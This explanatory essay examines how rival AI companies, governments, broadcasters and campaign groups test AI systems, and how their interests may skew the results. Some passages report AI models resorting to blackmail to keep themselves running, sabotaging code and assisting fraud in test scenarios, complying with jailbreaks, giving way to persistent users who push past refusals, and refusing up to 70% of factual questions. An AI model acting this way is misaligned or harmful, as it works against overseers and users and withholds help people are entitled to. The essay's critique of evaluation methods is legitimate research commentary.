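In June and July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their internal safety tests on the other's publicly available models. Both published their results on 27 August. Each company relaxed some safeguards outside the model that would have interfered with the tests. OpenAI (2025) compared Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 with four of its own models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini.

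| OpenAI's test | Result | How the set-up may have skewed it |
|---|---|---|
| Users try to talk the model out of its standing instructions | Claude did best, slightly ahead of o3 | People had found the attacks by probing OpenAI's models, which helped Claude |
| 60 forbidden questions, each disguised in about 20 ways | Claude scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini | The automatic grader made more mistakes on Claude's answers |
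| Factual questions without web access | Claude refused up to 70%; o3 and o4-mini answered more and made more errors | The ranking depends on how refusals count |
| 13 scenarios that tempt the model to deceive, 100 runs each | Almost no difference between the companies | Nearly all the scenarios were built to catch OpenAI's smaller reasoning models |

OpenAI disclosed all of these problems except the one about how refusals count. On that, it said it preferred a refusal to a wrong answer but thought that so many refusals limited Claude's usefulness. The way refusals count can change which model looks better. Suppose one model answers 30 of 100 questions and gets 15 right, while another answers 96 and gets 48 right. Both are right half the time when they answer, but the first makes 15 errors and the second makes 48. A test that counts errors therefore favours the first model, while a test that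 counts correct answers favours the second. On one of the two factual tests, OpenAI found that o3 and the Claude models had roughly equal ratios of right to wrong answers.

OpenAI's staff read many of the apparent failures on the forbidden questions and concluded that grader errors explained most of Claude's deficit. The grader tended to mark subtle refusals as compliance. The correction helped a competitor, and OpenAI could have left the original scores alone if it had wanted only to win.

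Anthropic's half of the exercise also produced results against the company's interest. An unofficial summary, *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, reports that o3 behaved better than Claude Opus 4 on most of the dimensions Anthropic tested. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini were more willing than the Claude models to help with misuse, and gave detailed assistance with drug synthesis, bioweapons and terrorist attacks. In contrived scenarios, every model tested sometimes resorted to blackmail to keep itself running.

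The summary also lists ways in which Anthropic's set-up may have handicapped OpenAI's models. Most of the tests passed tool calls as plain text, which is not how OpenAI advises programmers to use its reasoning models. Claude models acted as the investigator and did much of the scoring. Each company knew its own models far better than the other's, and OpenAI was just as cautious about its own tests, writing that it was not aiming for "exact, apples-to-apples comparisons".

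The findings about individual faults are therefore more reliable than the rankings. If GPT-4.1 gave instructions for an attack, better tools would not have made that answer harmless. But a small gap between o3 and Opus 4 could easily reverse under another tester. Publication also hurt OpenAI less than it might have, because it had launched GPT-5 earlier in August and could say it had since reduced several of the faults.

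*Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models from across the industry sabotaging code and assisting fraud in test scenarios. The group includes researchers from Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. Its earlier report listed Anthropic's own model, Claude, among those that blackmailed a user. A company that tests its own model in the same scenarios is less able to choose ones that only its competitors fail.

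### A test of political even-handedness

In November 2025 Anthropic published a test of political bias that ranked its models against four competitors. The company had a commercial reason to want a good result. Fortune (2025) described how the Trump administration's new procurement rules had made complaints of political bias a business risk for AI companies, and Anthropic was under particular pressure.

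In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic describes giving each model 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request for the Democratic case on healthcare and one for the Republican case. Claude Sonnet 4.5 then graded whether the two answers in each pair were equally helpful, detailed and well supported.

| Model | Even-handedness | System prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (Google) | 97% | None |
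| Grok 4 (xAI) | 96% | xAI's |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (Anthropic) | 95% | Anthropic's |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (Anthropic) | 94% | Anthropic's |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | 89% | None |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 66% | Meta's |

Two competitors ranked above Claude, which is good evidence against a crude bias in the grading. If the grader, Claude Sonnet 4.5, favoured its own output, as AI graders tend to, the effect was too weak to put Claude first.

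The system prompts are a bigger problem for the comparison with GPT-5. Anthropic had recently added instructions to Claude's system prompt asking for the even-handed behaviour the test measures, and it acknowledged that system prompts can noticeably change the results. GPT-5 ran without a system prompt, so some of Claude's five- or six-point lead over it could come from the instructions. Gemini scored highest without a system prompt, so a model can do well without one, but that doesn't show how GPT-5 would have scored with one. Running Claude without a system prompt would have shown how much the instructions contributed.

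Anthropic called the leads of Gemini and Grok very small and the four top models similar. If the 1,350 pairs were independent yes-or-no questions, the three-point gap between Gemini and Sonnet 4.5 would have a standard error of about 0.8 points, so chance would rarely produce it. The real uncertainty is larger because many pairs share a topic. Still, Anthropic treated a three-point deficit as a tie and a five-point lead as a difference, in both cases favoring its own models.

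To check the grader, Anthropic also had GPT-5 grade a sample. The two graders agreed on 92% of individual judgements of even-handedness, compared with 85% agreement in a similar exercise with human graders. Disagreement on 8% of judgements can still shift a score near the top of the scale substantially. If one grader passes 94 of 100 pairs and another disagrees about eight of them, the second grader's total could be anywhere from 86 to 98. The two graders' scores for the models had a correlation of 0.86, but with only six models, a single outlier such as Llama 4 can raise the correlation considerably.

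The graders also differed most on Llama 4. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer was polite and neutral but never did what the user had asked. Claude graded such pairs as failures. Anthropic's stricter reading seems better for a test of equal help, though it is also closer to what Anthropic trains Claude to do.

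The main reason for caution is that Anthropic rewards Claude in training for discussing politics in a balanced way and then measures balance. OpenAI had published its own test a month earlier, and Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) notes that OpenAI's test found GPT-5 less politically biased than any previous OpenAI model. Each company's model did well under that company's definition of bias. Anthropic conceded that other definitions could give quite different results, and it released its prompts and grading instructions so that others could rerun the test.

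Anthropic also corrected an error in the first version, which understated how often Sonnet 4.5 acknowledged opposing views, giving 28% instead of 35%. The correction moved Sonnet from behind Grok 4 and Llama 4 to ahead of both on that measure. The original error had hurt Anthropic, so it can hardly have been a deliberate attempt to flatter Claude, even though correcting it helped the company.

### Apple and "The Illusion of Thinking"

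In June 2025 Apple researchers reported in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh et al., 2025) that reasoning models from Anthropic, DeepSeek and OpenAI fail completely once a puzzle becomes complex enough. They tested the models on four puzzles whose size they could adjust. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of *n* disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution takes 2^*n* − 1 moves. In River Crossing, pairs of actors and agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is present.

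Accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size in every puzzle. The models also used fewer tokens for reasoning as the puzzles approached that size, although the models had plenty left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had failed to develop general problem-solving abilities.

In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, Lawsen (2025) raised two main objections to Apple's tests. The more damaging one was that Apple had scored models as failing River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat for three, which have no solution. The other was that long answers might exceed the models' output limits, or that models might cut them short to save space. Several models succeeded when asked for a short program that solves the 15-disk Tower of Hanoi, although Lawsen ran too few trials to estimate their success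 rate precisely.

The table tests the output-limit objection using Lawsen's own figure of about 10 tokens per move and the 64,000-token limit that Apple gave most of the models. The last column gives a hypothetical model's chance of a perfect solution if it gets each move right 99.5% of the time.

| Disks | Moves | Tokens for the answer | Chance of no mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | 86% |
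| 7 | 127 | 1,270 | 53% |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | 28% |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | 0.6% |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | almost 0% |
| 15 | 32,767 | 327,670 | almost 0% |

The limit rules out a written answer for 15 disks, but it can't explain failures at 8 disks. In a revised version, Lawsen accepted that most models failed well below the limit and argued that they chose to stop. Apple's data count against this, because the models typically made a wrong move about 40 or 50 moves into the 8-disk puzzle.

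The last column suggests another explanation for the collapse. A small, constant chance of error on each move would produce a steep fall in perfect solutions without a sudden loss of reasoning ability. This explanation doesn't fit all the evidence either. With a constant error rate, the first mistake should come at about the same point whatever the number of disks, but one model made its first mistake after move 100 with 10 disks and before move 50 with 12.

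Shojaee and colleagues revised the paper in response, removing Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks and River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. They replied that most models already failed River Crossing with three pairs, which needs only 11 moves. They also rejected the request for a program, arguing that it tests something else because models have probably seen the standard program in training. The paper was about whether models can carry out long chains of steps themselves, although that distinction won't matter to a customer who only wants the puzzle solved.

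A later rerun supported Apple on one puzzle and its critics on another. In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Apple had not tested. They asked it for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, so that no answer had to be long, and it still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model working together did worse, as they often got stuck in loops. On solvable River Crossing puzzles, however, the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. The model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat for four, and struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves work.

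Apple was well behind the companies whose models it tested, so evidence that reasoning models were overrated could have made its position look better. But that stake explains little beyond what the paper's flaws already explain. An academic group could just as easily have missed that some of the puzzles were impossible, and the Tower of Hanoi result held up when researchers at Spain's national research council reran the test. Apple's interests might explain the paper's sweeping title, but so might any researcher's wish to be read. The paper acknowledges that its puzzles cover a narrow slice of reasoning.

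Lawsen's reply also had a connection to the models being tested. He credits Anthropic's Claude Opus with most of the writing, and Claude models were among those Apple had criticised. Readers don't need to decide whether this influenced the reply, because anyone can check that six pairs cannot cross the river in a boat that holds three people.

### A government tests foreign models

States can also act as rivals. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) belongs to the US Department of Commerce, which promotes American industry. In September 2025 CAISI compared three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek with four American ones on 19 benchmarks and reported that DeepSeek trailed in performance, cost, security and adoption. When testers used a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American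 reference models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the results as proof that "American AI dominates".

DeepSeek's 94% is hard to attribute to CAISI's stake, since a model that complies with nearly every malicious request has a serious weakness whoever finds it. The American models' 8% is less certain, because their developers may have trained them to resist that particular technique, and a tester who worked equally hard to find each model's weak point might have got a higher figure. The models also differ in access, because anyone can download DeepSeek's and run them without outside filters, while companies such as Anthropic can put filters around models that customers reach only through their service. The fairest comparison is therefore with OpenAI's gpt-oss, which is also downloadable and was one of the four American models tested.

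CAISI's choice of tasks is easier to criticise. CAISI measured how often models repeated misleading narratives of the Chinese Communist Party, and found that DeepSeek's models did so more often. That result is useful, but CAISI did not test for misleading narratives from Washington, so it could find political distortion on only one side.

In May 2026 CAISI, which is part of the US Commerce Department, published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro. It estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier, a result that suits the department. It also found the model cheaper than a comparable small American model on most of the benchmarks where it compared costs, the reverse of what it had found in 2025. The new cost result is more persuasive because it goes against the department's interest. The eight-month estimate depends more on which benchmarks CAISI included, because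 a model can be a year behind in one skill and level in another.

### Contracts that restrict testing

A company can also discourage unwelcome comparisons through its terms of service. In the 1980s the database company Oracle did badly in tests by the computer scientist David DeWitt, and it later barred customers from publishing benchmark results without its permission. Programmers still call such a term a DeWitt clause. It lets the vendor permit favourable results and block the rest, much like selective reporting. Amazon's cloud business has used a better rule, which lets customers publish benchmarks if they disclose enough for others to repeat them and allow Amazon to test their products in return.

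AI companies more often restrict the use of their models to build competing ones, which can affect testing because the same account can serve both purposes. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* reports that Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access soon after the 2025 exercise, in a dispute over terms of use. Both companies said the dispute had nothing to do with the tests. A tester that competes with the model's developer can still lose access for reasons unrelated to its findings, and then nobody can repeat the work with the same permissions.

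A seller could make a competitor's model look bad by running it through a hosting company that lowers its score. *IB²* (Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan, 2026), a benchmark from Iterate.ai, which sells AI software to businesses, compared eleven AI systems on 128 office tasks, such as reading spreadsheets and querying databases. The same downloadable model scored 26 out of 100 through one host and 62 through another. The first host accepted only four images per request, although some tasks needed thirteen, and the second cut off long answers.

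Their rules also limit one kind of selective reporting. The software that decides whether to retry a failed request has no access to the correct answer or the score, so it can't give a favoured system extra chances after wrong answers. Failures stay in the main score even if a retry succeeds, except for brief connection faults.

Stenstrom and colleagues report several weaknesses that readers could not have found themselves. They ran each system once and had no human scores for comparison. In one run, two requests were resent after connection faults. They did not know which tasks the requests belonged to, and they calculated that this could have changed the score by up to 2.86 points. They therefore did not claim a clear boundary between the top groups, even though their standard analysis had found one.

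The tasks remain secret. This keeps developers from training on them, but readers can't check whether the tasks resemble the work that Iterate.ai's own products do best. The report also withholds the name of the host that passed all the technical checks the first two had failed. That host's terms prohibit benchmarking, so the report calls it "Provider P", and customers who want to use it can't find out which one it is.

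## Checking tests by publishers and campaign groups

News publishers compete with AI assistants for readers, sell articles to the assistants' developers, and sometimes sue those developers. Evidence that assistants get the news wrong helps publishers in all three roles. Campaign groups need findings that interest the public and persuade lawmakers, so they have a reason to favour simple tests with alarming results.

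### Twenty-two broadcasters grade four assistants

In May and June 2025, 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries asked ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity the same 30 news questions. The BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters, led the study and published it that October. According to the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 271 journalists graded 2,709 answers to these questions. They assessed accuracy, sourcing, context, the separation of opinion from fact, and any opinions the assistant had added. They found at least one significant problem in 45% of the answers, which for accuracy meant an error that could materially mislead the reader.

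The table gives the direction in which each design choice probably pushed that figure.

| Design choice | Probable effect on the 45% |
|---|---|
| Graders did not see the assistants' names | Little; this protects one assistant against another, but not AI answers in general |
| Broadcasters lifted the blocks that keep assistants off their sites | Lower |
| Questions came from real searches, and organisers did not choose them for difficulty | Lower than in a test designed to cause errors |
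| Organisers fixed the questions well in advance | Lower, because assistants struggle with stories that are still changing |
| Project teams rechecked the problems that graders had marked as significant | Lower |
| Broadcasters' own staff did the grading | Higher |
| Prompts asked for the broadcaster's own material | Higher |
| Broadcasters used the free versions | Unclear |
| One significant problem of any kind was enough | Higher |

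The recheck was more likely to lower the count than to raise it, like Anthropic's follow-up of only the alarming answers in its staff survey. The recheck was also not independent, because the project teams worked for the same broadcasters.

Using their own staff helped publishers catch errors, such as when a journalist at Czech Radio spotted that Perplexity was wrong to say Czech law bans surrogacy. But journalists may judge the use of their own articles more strictly than other readers would. Spain's RTVE objected that ChatGPT had described a French politician as lacking "experience" when the source suggested he lacked "preparation". Other errors were clear-cut, such as Copilot naming Francis as the current Pope and giving the date of his death in the same answer.

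A typical prompt began "Use NPR sources where possible". The broadcasters wanted to see how assistants handled their material, and graders did not mark an answer down for using other sources. But few ordinary users would add such a request, and it could steer an assistant away from the best source. When the Finnish broadcaster Yle asked ChatGPT in Swedish who the Pope was, ChatGPT cited two sources, one of which was the Wikipedia page about Yle.

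Most people probably used the free versions. In a test of eight AI search tools, Columbia Journalism Review found that the premium chatbots gave more confidently incorrect answers than the free ones.

The broadcasters also reported a result that weakened their case. Among the BBC's own answers, the share with a significant problem fell from 51% to 37% between the winter of 2024 and the summer of 2025. Chance would rarely produce a fall that large with 362 answers in the first round and 237 in the second. However, the questions had changed, with fewer about developing stories in the second round, so easier questions may explain some of the improvement.

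### The headline figure without Gemini

The study's appendix gives enough detail to recalculate the results for each assistant. The table's last column covers factual errors other than misquotation.

| Assistant | Answers | Any significant problem | Sourcing problem | Factual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 678 | 36% | 160 (24%) | 135 (20%) |
| Copilot | 675 | 37% | 104 (15%) | 124 (18%) |
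| Perplexity | 681 | 30% | 101 (15%) | 111 (16%) |
| Gemini | 675 | 76% | 483 (72%) | 94 (14%) |
| All four | 2,709 | 45% | 848 (31%) | 464 (17%) |
| All except Gemini | 2,034 | about 34% | 365 (18%) | 370 (18%) |

Gemini wrote a quarter of the answers but accounted for 57% of the significant sourcing problems. Without it, the share of answers with such problems falls from 31% to 18%, and the headline figure falls from 45% to about 34%. Yet Gemini had the lowest rate of significant factual errors. Both results are possible because the study counted an answer with no direct link to a source as a significant sourcing problem, even if everything in it was true, and Gemini often named a broadcaster without linking to it. A missing link is a real fault, because readers can't easily check the answer and the broadcaster loses a visit, but it isn't a factual error.

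When it announced the study, the EBU said that AI "routinely misrepresents news content". The most relevant figure in the report is that 15% of answers that used a participating broadcaster's material misrepresented it through significant inaccuracies. An error in about one answer in seven is a serious problem for a news organisation, but "routinely" suggests a higher rate.

None of these figures has a baseline, because the journalists did not grade human-written answers or search results in the same way. The report does acknowledge that all media organisations sometimes make errors of this type. Journalists from unconnected organisations could regrade a random sample of the saved answers, mixed with short answers written by reporters, to find out how much the broadcasters' standards affected the result. Asking each question with and without the request for the broadcaster's sources would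 show how much the prompt mattered.

### What the broadcasters asked for

The report's foreword calls on AI companies to reduce errors and regularly publish their results by language and country, and the findings support both requests. It also calls for publishers to have more control over whether and how assistants use their work, and for regulators to consider how prominently assistants show public broadcasters' content. The study did not test either idea. The broadcasters gave the assistants access to their sites, so the study had no answers produced without access for comparison. Columbia Journalism Review found that chatbots could still cite publishers incorrectly after their developers signed deals with those publishers, so licensing does not guarantee accuracy.

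According to the foreword, the *Financial Times* had lost 25% to 30% of its visits from search. Publishers can reasonably worry about this, but they could lose those readers even if every AI answer were correct. A demand for compensation or control therefore needs an argument separate from the error rate.

The companies said publicly that they were already working on the problem. OpenAI and Microsoft had previously acknowledged that their models sometimes invent facts, and Google had said it welcomed feedback on Gemini. Perplexity advertised 93.9% accuracy for its Deep Research mode, based on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with one right answer each. The broadcasters had instead asked Perplexity's free default version open questions about the news. The 93.9% score therefore doesn't contradict their result, and it is of little use for judging the free version.

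### Chatbots against search engines

NPR, an American public broadcaster that took part in the EBU study, later ran a test with NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites and sells data on false claims. In this test, chatbots did better than search engines. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes how they took 15 false stories spread by Russia, China or Iran and wrote two questions about each. One question was neutral, and the other assumed the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled.

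In *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds* (Abu-Fadel, 2026), six chatbots failed to challenge the false story in 12 of 180 answers (7%), and four search engines failed in 18 of 120 searches (15%). This result went against both testers' interests, because NPR competes with chatbots for its audience and NewsGuard has more to sell if chatbots repeat falsehoods. In NewsGuard's own monitoring, the top ten chatbots returned false claims 35% of the time in August 2025, according to The Next Web's *ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok are not ready to brief American voters* (2026).

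The chatbots' 7% failure rate depends on a lenient definition of failure. NPR graded each answer as a debunk, muddled or a complete failure, and the 7% counts only complete failures. About three-quarters of the answers were debunks, so counting muddled answers as failures would raise the rate to about 25%. NPR was also lenient with search engines, passing a page of results if even one relevant link did not uncritically repeat the falsehood.

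One of the four search engines was Russia's Yandex. If Yandex accounted for 12 of the 18 failures, the other three engines failed in 6 of 90 searches, the same 7% rate as the chatbots. Concluding that chatbots are safer than Google therefore requires the count for each engine. With only 15 stories, a few unusual ones could also change the comparison.

Google said its products had performed well but disagreed with the method, because many "failed" responses contained useful context and links, and because such questions are rare. The first objection is about which responses should count as failures. For instance, Meta AI attributed a false story to a French magazine that had never published it, but warned in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation. If NPR published every answer with its grade, readers could apply their own standard. As for the second objection, an answer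 to a rare question can still be bad, though fewer people would see it.

Since Microsoft's response, the queries that NPR reported to it as failures no longer produce an AI summary, so repeating them would make Microsoft's product look better than it is on new queries. Anyone rerunning the test would need to ask every product, on the same day, about false stories that the companies had not seen.

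NPR's article also describes a working paper by Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich, which found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when reliable sources were scarce and questionable ones plentiful. If broadcasters get the control they demand and reputable publishers use it to block assistants, some answers could get worse.

### How The New York Times got its articles out of ChatGPT

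*The New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. As evidence, it submitted 100 examples in which OpenAI's GPT-4, given the beginning of a *Times* article, continued with long passages almost identical to the original. OpenAI replied that the newspaper had paid someone to "hack" its products and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get such unusual results. It also objected that the prompts contained parts of the articles. The newspaper answered that it had used OpenAI's products only to look for evidence of copying.

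The number of attempts matters for some claims but not for others. A model is extremely unlikely to produce several paragraphs of a particular article by chance, so even one success in 20,000 attempts is strong evidence that the model has memorised the text. The same success would be poor evidence that readers use ChatGPT to avoid paying for the newspaper. If 20,000 attempts produced 100 copied articles, for example, the success rate would be 0.5%, even for someone who already had the opening of the article and was trying to get the rest.

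Because the *Times* had a stake in the result, it had a reason to choose the articles GPT-4 was most likely to reproduce. Famous or widely copied articles probably appear many times in training data, which makes a model more likely to memorise them. To measure how common copying was, a tester could draw *Times* articles at random, give the model the same number of opening words from each, and allow a fixed number of attempts. The tester would count only copied words that were not in the prompt. Articles published after the model's training ended would serve as a control, because any overlap with them could come only from common phrases, quotations or a web search. The test would need the 2023 version of GPT-4, since OpenAI described the copying as a bug it was working to fix.

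### Members of Congress and arrest photographs

Campaign groups were testing AI products before chatbots became common. In July 2018 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which wanted Congress to halt police use of face recognition, used Amazon's Rekognition service to compare photographs of all 535 members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs. The software falsely matched 28 members with people who had been arrested. The choice of subjects suited the ACLU's campaign, because the errors affected some of the politicians it hoped to persuade.

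Rekognition gives each match a confidence score, and the customer sets the threshold a score must reach for the match to count. The ACLU used the default threshold of 80%. Amazon objected that police should use 99%. It reported that its own test at that threshold, with a database of more than 850,000 faces, had produced no false matches. The ACLU replied that nothing prevented police from leaving the default in place. A sheriff's office in Oregon that used Rekognition later told journalists it did not set a threshold.

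The error rate also depends on what the tester counts. The ACLU counted people, and the software falsely matched 28 of 535, or 5%. But it made about 13.4 million comparisons (535 × 25,000), of which about one in 480,000 was wrong. The rate per person is more useful to someone worried about being falsely matched, and it rises with the size of the database. At the ACLU's error rate, a database of 850,000 photographs would give each person about an 84% chance of at least one false match, assuming the errors are independent. Amazon's result of zero with such a large database suggests the threshold made a very large difference.

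A stricter threshold also makes the software miss more genuine matches, which gives police a reason to lower it. An outsider could settle the technical part of the dispute by running the same photographs at thresholds of 80%, 95% and 99% and publishing both the false matches and the missed matches. The policy question also depends on which settings police use, and only a survey or an inspection of police systems could establish those.

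The ACLU also found that people of colour made up 39% of the false matches but 20% of Congress. If race made no difference, a gap at least that large would appear in 28 false matches only about 1.5% of the time. This is fairly strong evidence of a disparity at the 80% setting, but the size of the disparity is uncertain because there were so few matches.

### Chatbots and voting rules

A similar dispute about settings arose in the autumn of 2026 over chatbots and the American midterm elections. Innovating for the Public Good (IFPG), a non-profit, commissioned Dewey Digital, part of a consulting firm founded by Democratic campaign strategists, to test seven AI products. Eight days before the election, IFPG's founder announced the second set of results in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026).

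The researchers took questions word for word from Google's most common search suggestions and asked them about 63 close races. In a sample from October, 13.9% of the answers about how to vote contained something outdated or inaccurate, and 5.9% could have misled a voter, for example about a deadline. The error rate on these questions was about 33% for Claude, 25% for Copilot and 10% for ChatGPT. Dewey Digital collected 151,872 answers in total, but these error rates come only from the October sample.

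As in the broadcasters' study, rates varied widely between products. If each of the seven products gave the same number of answers, the four without a published rate averaged about 7%. Leaving out Claude and Copilot would lower the overall rate from 13.9% to about 8%.

The testers had political and commercial interests. The study included questions based on attacks against Democratic candidates in ten races, but the announcement mentions no matching set about Republicans. Dewey Digital's head, Tim Chambers, said the findings would help people "prepare for AI strategies", a service a consulting firm could sell. Neither interest is an obvious reason to make Claude look worse than ChatGPT on registration deadlines, and anyone can check a deadline on a state's official website. These interests matter more for the choice of topics and how alarming the announcement sounds.

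Anthropic objected that some of Claude's safeguards might have been inactive because IFPG did part of its research through an API, according to Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026), which summarises NPR's reporting. Programmers use an API to build a model into their own software, and it can leave out instructions and features that ordinary users get. IFPG replied that it had compared Claude's API and web answers internally and found them similar.

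That reply addresses the objection directly, but to judge it, outsiders need to see the comparison, including how many voting questions it covered and whether IFPG asked them on the same dates in both places. The dates matter because Claude was changing. In mid-October, The News International's *Anthropic to add official US voting information to Claude ahead of midterms* (2026) reported that Claude would start using a database from the non-profit Democracy Works. Answers from early and late October might therefore have come from quite different products.

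Nobody can now repeat the test on the website as it was in early October, so the best evidence would be IFPG's saved answers from both interfaces. Before the next election, a tester could ask both interfaces the same questions on the same day and have someone who doesn't know which interface gave each answer grade them against official state information. About 170 answers from each would usually be enough to detect a fall in the error rate from 33% to 20%.

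Anthropic also told NPR that about 0.01% of American conversations with Claude in one week of September were requests for advice on whom or what to vote for. That figure excludes questions about how to vote. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that more than 5% of American conversations on Claude.ai on Election Day were about elections or voting. Mistakes about voting rules could therefore affect many more people than the 0.01% figure suggests.

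The 0.01% figure was a response to a separate test that NPR ran. NPR posed as a liberal, a conservative and an independent voter in New York, and all five chatbots it tested initially declined to recommend candidates. When NPR said the voter was in a hurry and kept asking, four of the chatbots gave lists to the liberal and the conservative, but none did for the independent. OpenAI complained that the experiment deliberately sought a particular response. That is a good objection to any claim about how often voters get such lists, but not to the finding that a little persistence could get around the refusals.

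Other tests of election answers have produced very different error rates. *Voters Are Turning to AI for Election Help* (Nix, *Time*, 2026) covered one, and Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026) covered another by Forum AI.

| Test | What counted as a fault | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| IFPG, all questions | A clear factual error | 5.1% |
| IFPG, voting questions | A mistake that could mislead a voter | 5.9% |
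| IFPG, voting questions | Anything outdated or inaccurate | 13.9% |
| Study reported by Nix | An incomplete or outdated voting answer | Nearly a third |
| Forum AI, election questions | At least one factual error | Nearly 36% |
| Forum AI, election questions | A failure on accuracy, bias or choice of sources | 90% |

Much of the range comes from differences in what counts as a fault. Forum AI's figure rises from 36% to 90% for the same answers, depending on the definition. The choice of questions can also matter. ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, asked about ten states chosen partly because their election rules had recently changed or were in dispute. This is a sensible way to find dangerous mistakes, but it probably produces a higher error rate than a random selection would.

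### One question about voter ID

The Media Research Center (MRC), a conservative group that campaigns against what it sees as censorship and bias in the media and technology companies, published its own test on Election Day. Ruiz (2026), in *ChatGPT Is ONLY Top AI Model to Say 'No' to Photo ID*, reports that MRC researchers asked six chatbots whether people should have to show photo ID to vote, and that only ChatGPT answered "No". The article contrasts this answer with majority support for the requirement among Americans, but that support does not make the answer factually wrong.

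A single question is also weak evidence of a difference between chatbots. If the researchers asked each of the six once, and each had the same one-in-six chance of answering "No", exactly one would answer "No" 40% of the time. The MRC could have asked every chatbot the question 20 times, in several wordings, and published how often each took a side.

An earlier MRC test had consequences despite a similar weakness. In 2025 the group asked six chatbots to rank the last five presidents on antisemitism. American Thinker's *‘Show us the code’* (2025) describes how Missouri's attorney general cited the result in letters to four technology companies. In the letter to Microsoft, the Missouri Attorney General (2025) wrote that three chatbots, including Microsoft's Copilot, had put Donald Trump last. But the office's press release, quoted by Reason, named the three as ChatGPT, Meta AI and Gemini. The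 two accounts can't both be right. The saved answers would show which one was wrong, but not that any ranking was false, because the question asks for a judgement.

The MRC may still be right that ChatGPT leans left. *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* (Hindi, 2026) describes an analysis by *The Washington Post* in which ChatGPT presented left-leaning arguments more often than the other chatbots. That broader test is much better evidence than one question about voter ID, and the MRC's politics are no reason to dismiss a conclusion that others have reached separately.

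MRC Free Speech America (2025) disputed OpenAI's claim that less than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses showed any sign of political bias. OpenAI's figure can't be compared directly with the MRC's complaint because it covers all of ChatGPT's traffic, most of which has nothing to do with politics. If one response in 100 were political, an overall rate of 0.01% would mean bias in 1% of the political ones. For a fair comparison, OpenAI would need to publish the rate for political questions alone and have people from both parties grade a sample of the answers.

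## Hiding identities from those who grade

A grader who doesn't know which company's system wrote an answer can't deliberately favour that company, and is less likely to favour it by accident. *Blinding* means hiding information from people when it could sway their judgement. An evaluator can use it in four places.

| Hidden information | Hidden from | Bias it guards against |
|---|---|---|
| System's name | Graders | Marking a company's answers up or down |
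| Developer's identity | Whoever writes the prompts and sets up the tools | Working harder on one system than on another |
| Group labels in the results | Analyst | Dropping items or choosing a calculation because of who gains |
| Test questions | Developer | Training or tuning a model on the test |

Blinding the analyst takes little work. A colleague replaces the systems' names with letters until the analyst has decided which items to drop and how to calculate the result. Hiding the developer's identity from the person who sets up the test is much harder, because that person needs to know which tools and settings suit the model, and can often learn who made it by asking it.

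Blinding does not correct for tasks that favor one side. All the drug trials that Oostrom compared were double-blind, and the sponsors' drugs still did better.

### When assessors know who got the treatment

In some medical trials, two assessors judged the same patients, but only one of them knew who had received the treatment. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports three analyses in which Hróbjartsson and colleagues pooled such trials. For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, unblinded assessors saw more benefit, with an odds ratio 0.64 times that of blinded assessors. If half of untreated patients relapsed and blinded assessors found that 44% of treated patients did, unblinded assessors would put the treated figure at about 33%.

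The estimate of 0.64 is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.43 to 0.96. But the results of the other two analyses are in the same direction, with a ratio of 0.73 for the time until an event and an effect 0.23 standard deviations larger for outcomes measured on a scale. According to *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials*, earlier reviews put the exaggeration at 27% to 68%, depending on the type of outcome.

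Comparisons between separate trials give less support. Four studies that mixed objective and subjective outcomes found no effect on average, with a ratio of 1.01. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* compared 858 trials and found a ratio of 1.00 for side effects and almost the same for subjective ones. However, trials with and without blinded assessors may also differ in their patients and methods. *The impact of blinding on trial results* therefore places more confidence in comparisons within the same trial, although there are few of them.

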